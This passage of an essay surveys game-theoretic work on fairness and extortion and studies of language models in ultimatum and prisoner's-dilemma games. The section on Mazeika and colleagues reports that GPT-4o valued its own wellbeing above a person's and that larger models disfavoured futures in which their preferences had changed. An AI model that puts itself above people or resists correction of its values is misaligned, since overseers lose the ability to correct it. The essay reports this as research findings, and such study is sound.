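Press and Dyson keep the extortioner fixed and let the other player adapt. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) let the extortioner adapt instead, and look for fixed "unbending" strategies against which it earns less the more it demands.

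Suppose Bob always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and also after a round in which he defected and Ann cooperated. He cooperates with probability 1/8 after a round in which he cooperated and she defected, and with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. By the same kind of calculation as before, his average payoff falls short of 3 by twice as much as hers. This relation and the one Ann enforces together determine both payoffs.

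| Ann's multiple | Ann's average if Bob gives in | Ann's average if Bob is unbending | Bob's average if he is unbending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

Ann now does best with a multiple of 1, which gives them equal payoffs. Until she works this out, Bob does worse by being stubborn. While she sticks to a multiple of 3, he averages 1.40 instead of the 1.91 he could have had by giving in.

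The result therefore depends on Ann being willing to adapt her strategy to earn as much as she can. If she would rather beat Bob than do well herself, or can't change her strategy, he has nothing to gain by resisting. Chen and Fu note that in earlier experiments some people stopped resisting opponents who were paid extra for winning or whom they knew to be programs. Bob's strategy is fixed in this example, but when both players adapt, they enter an arms race much like the commitment races between bargainers. A player who responds quickly may earn more at first but give the other more influence later. Even so, Chen and Fu find that unbending players can be effective when they adapt quickly.

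Whether win-stay, lose-shift is unbending also depends on the payoffs. It isn't unbending in Ann and Bob's game, where the two payoffs from a one-sided defection add up to 5, more than the 2 that the pair gets from mutual defection. If a one-sided defection gave the pair less in total than mutual defection, win-stay, lose-shift would be unbending and would even earn more than the extortioner.

Fair and reciprocating agents are also more likely to survive if neither side has much more power than the other. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortion emerged readily when players had unequal power over each other.

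### When others can see an agent's preferences

The agents in these tournaments follow rules, but economists have also asked whether agents with fair preferences survive. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying this with models in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and the preferences that earn the highest payoffs spread. In such a model, a fair agent may maximise its own utility and still die out because its material payoff is too low.

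The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether proposers can tell which type of responder they face. Suppose some responders refuse any offer below 4 dollars out of 10, and the rest accept 1 dollar or more. A selfish proposer who can't tell them apart keeps 6 dollars by offering 4. If she offers 1, she keeps 9, but only when she meets an accepter. She therefore offers 4 if more than a third of responders are refusers, and 1 if fewer are.

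In that situation, refusers and accepters receive the same offers. Refusers do no better than accepters when offers are high and lose money whenever someone makes a low one, so their numbers fall. Once they drop below a third, everyone offers 1 dollar and the refusers get nothing.

Suppose proposers recognise a responder's type with probability *s*. When refusers are rare, a refuser gets 4 dollars if recognised and nothing otherwise, an average of 4*s*, while an accepter gets 1 dollar. Refusers therefore earn more if *s* is above a quarter. When refusers make up more than a third of the population, they earn more at any *s* above zero, because proposers offer 4 dollars to responders they don't recognise and 1 dollar to known accepters. As with Gauthier's constrained maximisers, a fair disposition needs others to recognise it, but here the recognition can be quite unreliable.

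In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general case, in which members of one population meet at random. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest payoff that two players can get by acting alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 3. A population of defectors isn't stable, because newcomers who cooperate with one another and defect on everyone else would earn as much as the defectors when they meet a defector, and more when they meet each other.

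If preferences are hidden, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, which in a prisoner's dilemma played once means mutual defection. A person who dislikes inequality could survive in such a population because she also defects against defectors, but her behaviour would be indistinguishable from theirs.

### Partly Kantian preferences

The result for hidden preferences assumes that agents meet at random. Often they don't, because people deal mostly with relatives, neighbours and others who learned the same habits. In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences survive when like tends to meet like. Their agents are the partly moral ones described earlier, who put some weight on what would happen if the other player acted as they do. If an agent plays *x* and the other plays *y*, the agent's utility is:

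*U* = (1 − *κ*) × *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × *π*(*x*, *x*)

Here *π*(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, and *κ* (kappa) is the weight on morality, which runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully Kantian one. Alger and Weibull proved that, under some technical conditions, the stable value of *κ* equals *σ* (sigma), a measure of how strongly agents tend to be matched with their own type. Any preferences that lead to different behaviour are open to invasion.

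To see why, suppose that everyone plays *y* and a few newcomers play *x*. A newcomer meets its own kind with probability sigma and everyone else with probability 1 − *σ*, so its average material payoff is:

(1 − *σ*) × *π*(*x*, *y*) + *σ* × *π*(*x*, *x*)

This is the same formula with sigma in place of kappa. If the existing agents' kappa equals sigma, they have already chosen the action that maximises this formula, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

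In a population of cooperators with a sigma of 0.6, a rare defector earns 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The cooperators earn 3, so the defector dies out. With a sigma of 0.25, the defector earns 4 and spreads. Cooperators are safe from defectors only if sigma is above one half, and agents who are more moral than their circumstances support lose out. When agents meet at random, sigma is 0 and only selfish behaviour is stable, which matches the result for hidden preferences. Kantian agents that survive don't necessarily divide things equally, as seen with Roemer's rule in the ultimatum game.

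### Why people might have evolved to reject unfair offers

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several explanations of why people turn down money. The simplest is that refusing is a mistake that loses the responder little. A responder who turns down 1 dollar out of 10 loses only that dollar, but if she would have accepted 2, the proposer loses the 8 he could have kept. Natural selection therefore removes stubborn responders slowly, and meanwhile proposers do well to offer a little more.

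Two well-known models of this kind, from 1995 and 2013, produce fairly high offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the offers are high mostly because of how the models treat mutations. In both, a mutant's minimum acceptable offer can be anything from nothing to the whole sum, with equal probability, so it averages about half the sum, regardless of its parent's minimum. When they allowed only small mutations, offers and minimums fell considerably. They could raise the averages again by making selection very weak, but then a population's offers were almost unrelated to what its responders would accept, whereas real offers do track what responders accept.

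Another possibility is that people are selfish but make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often the more money it loses them. A responder would then accept an offer of nothing half the time and any positive offer more often than not. In the experiments that Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled, people accepted offers of nothing significantly less than half the time and rejected some low positive offers more often than they accepted them. Selfish players who make mistakes should also choose lower minimum acceptable offers more often than higher ones, but minimums between 25% and 50% of the sum were more common than those below 25%. This also counts against the evolutionary models in which refusing never brings a benefit, since they too predict that the lowest minimum is the most common.

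A third explanation is that people evolved a dislike of inequality in other situations and bring it to the ultimatum game. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that models of those other situations, usually prisoner's dilemmas, produce altruism or perhaps spite, but not a dislike of inequality. They add that people who dislike inequality should respond to an offer the same way whoever made it and whatever the alternatives were. The experiments with 8/2 splits show that the alternatives matter. The evidence on who made the offer is more mixed, since people in one of those experiments rejected a computer's offers almost as often as a person's.

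The remaining explanation is commitment. Refusing still costs money, but being known as someone who refuses brings better offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen simulated a population in which proposers sometimes know the lowest offer a responder will accept. As proposers became more likely to know this minimum, the average minimum rose. Proposers also offered more to responders they knew nothing about, because those responders might refuse. People who evolved such a disposition might still refuse low offers in an anonymous experiment, where refusing earns them nothing.

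I think this is the best of the explanations they compare, but the case for it rests partly on ruling out the others. The simulation takes as given the chance that a proposer knows the responder's minimum, although responders with low minimums would want to hide them. Commitment by itself doesn't favour fairness either, because when proposers always know the minimum, responders can demand more than half. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect offers to stop at half because proposers find it easier to commit than responders do, but they don't model this. An account of why people reject unfair offers also has to explain why hardly anyone refused a low offer in some of the small-scale societies described earlier.

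### Competition between programs

The players in Axelrod's tournaments were programs, so those results apply directly to simple artificial agents. Programs can also make themselves recognisable in ways that people can't, for example by showing each other their code, as FairBot requires.

Programs that can't read each other's code may learn to recognise each other by their moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated a population of 164 strategies in which successful strategies replaced others. They had trained some strategies to do well under such selection, and a few of these developed a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which they recognised their own kind. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. This is closer to CliqueBot than to fair play, because a stranger that would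 cooperate doesn't know the handshake.

In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) studied software agents that deliver packages and can save effort by carrying one another's. Each agent records how much help it has given to and received from every other agent, and uses the balance to decide whether to help again. If the same agents deal with one another for long enough, those that return favours do better than selfish ones. But the reciprocating agents have to offer newcomers some help before they know who will return it, and a selfish agent can collect these first favours from each of them in turn.

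Sen's agents need far fewer meetings before returning favours becomes worthwhile if they tell one another who has failed to return help and learn whose reports to trust. They need to learn this because a selfish agent may lie about the others. Sen accepts that selfishness is still the logical choice if agents meet only once or a very few times.

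## What trained AI systems do in bargaining and social dilemmas

The agents in Axelrod's tournaments followed strategies their programmers wrote. Developers instead train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first to continue text that people have written and then to be helpful assistants. They don't usually give a model a utility function or a rule for dividing money, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it behaves as if it had either.

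### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

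They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies at random around an average, so the agent usually picks the outcome with the higher average but sometimes picks the other. Suppose the kayak's utility averages 0.4, the fall in poverty averages 1, and the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 0.6. The agent would then choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

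Unlike Shah's function, these utilities could fail to fit the choices. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers tested the utilities on choices they hadn't used for fitting.

Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince, was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, far more often than chance but less often than a strict maximiser, which would always name it.

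Some of the fitted values were disturbing. They implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This resembles the case in which someone offers to remove Ann's concern for fairness, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that models resist such changes.

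The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed when the researchers rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or buried the questions in long software logs. The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers treat this as a way of expressing indifference, since counting such answers as 50–50 made the utilities fit much better.

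I don't think this shows that the models have complete preferences. A model that can't rank two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B", so it might default to one letter, just as an indifferent model might. Thornley's test, which adds a small bonus to one of the outcomes, could distinguish indifference from an inability to rank them.

### Whether the fitted utilities guide behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which supports the original finding.

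They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. They told the model about a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise.

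| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try harder improved their work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also weren't simply ignoring the promised outcomes, since harmful ones made their work worse. They may not have believed that the sponsor existed, but a person with the same doubt would probably still try a little harder for a cause she cared about.

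Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and others, in which models' preferences did predict the advice they gave about donations and what they refused to do. So the utilities seem to predict which outcome a model will favour but not how hard it will work to bring that outcome about, whereas a maximiser's utilities would predict both.

Models that choose consistently can still be inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that Ann would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a kettle, it should also estimate that she would pay 10 dollars to swap the kettle for the lamp. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. The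 models were judging someone else's preferences, which a program that bargains for Ann also has to do.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared the preferences that models showed in questionnaires with those they showed in games. They tested three models with around 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model answered 15 sets of questions about dividing money and paying for environmental benefits, some taken from experimental economics and others newly designed to resemble them. Each also played three two-player games: a public good game, one in which the players must contribute enough to avoid a likely loss, and one in which they can exhaust a shared resource.

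The researchers fitted a utility function with weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. They allowed for random errors, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action, so that they wouldn't mistake poor play for selfishness.

All three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own in the questionnaires, but gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. Suppose each token that a player contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 0.8. A player that weights both payoffs equally would contribute everything, since 0.8 is more than 0.5, while one that weights only its own would contribute nothing. The models gave almost no weight to the gap between payoffs in either setting, so a dislike of inequality explains little of their behaviour.

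Before each game, the researchers told the model what fixed rule its partner would follow. A model might reasonably give less weight to a partner that is obviously a script, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the results from one game helped the researchers predict play in the others. This is some evidence for stable preferences, but the researchers carried over the model's habits and errors along with its utilities, so the predictions may have succeeded partly because of the habits.

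### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other side was either a person or another AI. The researchers planned 50 runs for each combination, after early tests with 100 runs showed that the answers hardly varied. They gave the models no personality or instructions about fairness. The model gave an amount to offer and a reason when it was the proposer, and the lowest share it would accept when it was the responder.

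| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Most of these models are small, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, and all but GPT-5 mini ran on an ordinary laptop.

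GPT-5 mini played much as textbooks predict selfish players will. Two of the models offered more than half on average, which people rarely do. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful assistants has made some of them too generous, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

Offers varied widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. Four of the models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the share by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and by 5 to 9 points for the other three. Gemma offered a larger share as the sum grew, and GPT-5 mini's offers didn't depend on the sum. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't describe the models whose offers changed with the sum, because only shares matter in it.

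The models' behaviour also depended on who was playing. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of a 10-dollar stake when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. GPT-5 mini offered people roughly twice as much as it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people less than AIs. As a responder, Llama 3.2 usually accepted only offers of at least half, but it accepted much less when it played for itself against another AI.

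Some models recommended offers that they would themselves have rejected, so a person who followed the advice against a copy of the same model would get nothing. DeepSeek's model, for example, advised people facing an AI to offer 10% at every stake, but when responding to a person's offer it required at least about 27% of $10 and 13% of $10,000.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers lost, assuming that people refuse anything under 25%. A proposer would then earn the most by offering just enough for people to accept. When playing for itself against people, GPT-5 mini lost about 60% of that maximum, mainly because many of its offers were too low. Llama 3.2 lost about 77% because it gave so much away.

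*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, close to what people offer, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

In another of his games, both players demand a share at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total. Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41%. Two of them playing each other would therefore reach a deal but leave 18% to 36% of the money unclaimed. Models that cooperated more in other games didn't demand less in this one.

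### Repeated dilemmas

Affonso's prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's. The models knew it would last ten rounds and saw all the previous moves. He labelled the two actions with neutral letters so that words like "defect" wouldn't influence them. Across this and similar games, including public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

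| Model | Overall cooperation | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The overall cooperation rates are hard to compare because the models did not all face the same partners. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine most advanced models played only fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination. A model that copies its partner cooperates as often as its partner does, so its rate depends on which partners it faces. A model that responded as Opus 4.6 did would cooperate about 71% of the time with partners who cooperated in three quarters of rounds, but about 27% of the time with partners who cooperated in one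 quarter.

The models' responses to the other player's last move are more informative. Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat. It cooperates after only 4.5% of defections, far less often than generous tit-for-tat would, so two such models could keep retaliating against each other for a long time after a single mistake. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever the other player does. Llama 3.3 cooperates slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which makes little sense as a strategy.

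The last round comes closest to testing why a model cooperates, because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but in none in the tenth, as we would expect if it cooperated only to be treated well later. Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of its games in the tenth round, more than the 10% to 20% typical of people.

Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but admits that the model may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. An agent with no aims that just copied its partner's previous move would also cooperate in the last round whenever its partner had cooperated in the ninth. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know how often Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round with partners who had just cooperated.

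Cooperation rates also changed a great deal between versions. Google's Gemini Flash models cooperated 8.3% of the time in version 2.0 and 56.8% in version 3. Affonso reports a steady decline at OpenAI, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Some of this decline reflects a move to smaller models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, a company that has tested its bargaining program would be unwise to assume that the next version will behave the same way.

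The same model can also behave very differently in different studies. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperate when shown between 0 and 80 past rounds. Llama 3.3, which rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, cooperated in every round of this study's prisoner's dilemma when it answered without reasoning first. The difference is presumably due to the prompts or the opponents. Llama 4 Scout is hard to describe as having any fixed attitude to cooperation, because in one of the games it cooperated 0.7% of the time when shown two past rounds, 99.3% when shown three, and never when shown five.

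### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares such models with ones that answer directly and associates reasoning with greed. This may be because longer reasoning is more likely to identify defection as the option with the higher payoff.

Later evidence is more mixed. Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39% to 40% of cases either way, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without reasoning and 26.5% with it. Across all the models in the study, the company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

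*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares older models that answer directly with three that reason: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The reasoning models responded more to how their partner played and understood the games better. When cooperating was the best choice for each player whatever the other did, they always cooperated, while the older models sometimes did not. The reasoning models differed from one another in the last round, as Affonso's models did.

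Reasoning may therefore make cooperation more conditional rather than just rarer. A model that reasons is quicker to stop cooperating with a defector and quicker to identify when it loses nothing by cooperating. If so, whether a study finds that reasoning reduces cooperation will depend on the partners and games it uses.

### Training agents to be fair

The simplest way to make a learning agent fair is to reward it for fairness. De Jong and colleagues did this in simple bargaining games using Homo Egualis, a model of agents that dislike inequality. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave a similar dislike of inequality to agents learning in more complicated games, where the effects of selfish behaviour take time to appear, and this helped the agents cooperate.

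In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) instead left the agents selfish and gave them reputations. In their game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that another gains more. Everyone can see whether an agent's reputation is good or bad, and a social norm determines how each action changes it. Under a norm called "stern judging", for example, an agent earns a good reputation by helping those with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones. Under the more lenient "simple standing", an agent loses its good reputation only by refusing to help someone who has one.

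The agents belonged to two groups, and a norm could judge actions within a group differently from actions between groups. This gave 256 possible norms. Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group, so payoffs of 1.5 and 2 would score 0.75.

If the larger group refused to help, the smaller one couldn't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the larger group could do so without the smaller one's help. Agents that learned from their own payoffs could reach fair cooperation, though under fewer norms than in the mathematical analysis. When helping brought only a small benefit, they reached it only if some of them were cooperating from the start. These agents learned fairness as a policy and did not care about it. Whoever chose the norm largely determined whether the result was fair.

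Developers can also change a language model's preferences by further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the same choices as a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the experiments with sponsors and games suggest that changing a model's answers to such questions may not change its behaviour much.

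An easier method is to tell the model what to care about. Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 sets of priorities and then estimated the models' preferences from their play. When models were told to care only about equal payoffs, their estimated weight on equality averaged 0.98 out of 1. When they were told to care only about the partner's money, not their own, the partner's share of the weight on money averaged 0.93. Other instructions worked less reliably. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

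So a model can play fair or be selfish in these games, depending on what its user asks for. If the user says nothing about fairness, the model's behaviour depends more on its developer. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Under it, a model that negotiates for someone should be honest and considerate towards the other party, without representing that party's interests. The model should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return.

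Neither this guidance nor the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose specify how much of the 10 dollars a model should ask for. Affonso thinks Anthropic's models may cooperate at similar rates and give similar reasons because the company trains them on written principles, but he says his data can't establish the cause.

### Inferring aims from play

A model may contribute little to a public good because it cares little about others, fails to plan ahead, or gives later rewards less weight. It may cooperate because it cares about its partner, hopes for something in return, or misjudges what the partner will do. Abels and colleagues try to separate such explanations by fitting them all at once. Their method starts by assuming that the model is probably close to maximising some utility function, and departs from that assumption only as far as needed to fit the model's choices.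 It can therefore estimate what a model's utilities would be if it had them, but it isn't an impartial test of whether it has any.

Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's explanation of its offer doesn't reliably show how it reached that offer. In their experiment, many models' explanations still mentioned fairness after the models had stopped offering equal splits, and usually described it as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral advised one person to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to the other side, on the grounds that this made acceptance likely. Some explanations appealed to tit-for-tat, although the game had only one round.

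Language models were trained on text about the ultimatum game, so they might be repeating what people did in published experiments. Araujo and Uhlig think this plays little or no part, but they base that judgment on the models' explanations, so their own warning weakens it too.

It is easier to rule out an aim from how a model plays than to establish one. GPT-5 mini accepts almost any offer, so it has no strong dislike of getting less than the other player, at least in the conditions tested. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the last round is hard to reconcile with a wish to repay kindness for its own sake. But a model that keeps cooperating might have a preference for fairness, a separate aim of being fair, or only a habit learned from its training text.

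Researchers could narrow down the explanations with the experiments that separate them in people, such as offering a model the same 8/2 split with different alternatives. They can run such tests thousands of times at little cost, each with a model that has no memory of the last. They should also vary the wording and the story around the game. Affonso planned to do this but didn't on a large scale, and he didn't test negotiation in ordinary language, which is how most people would use a model to bargain for them.
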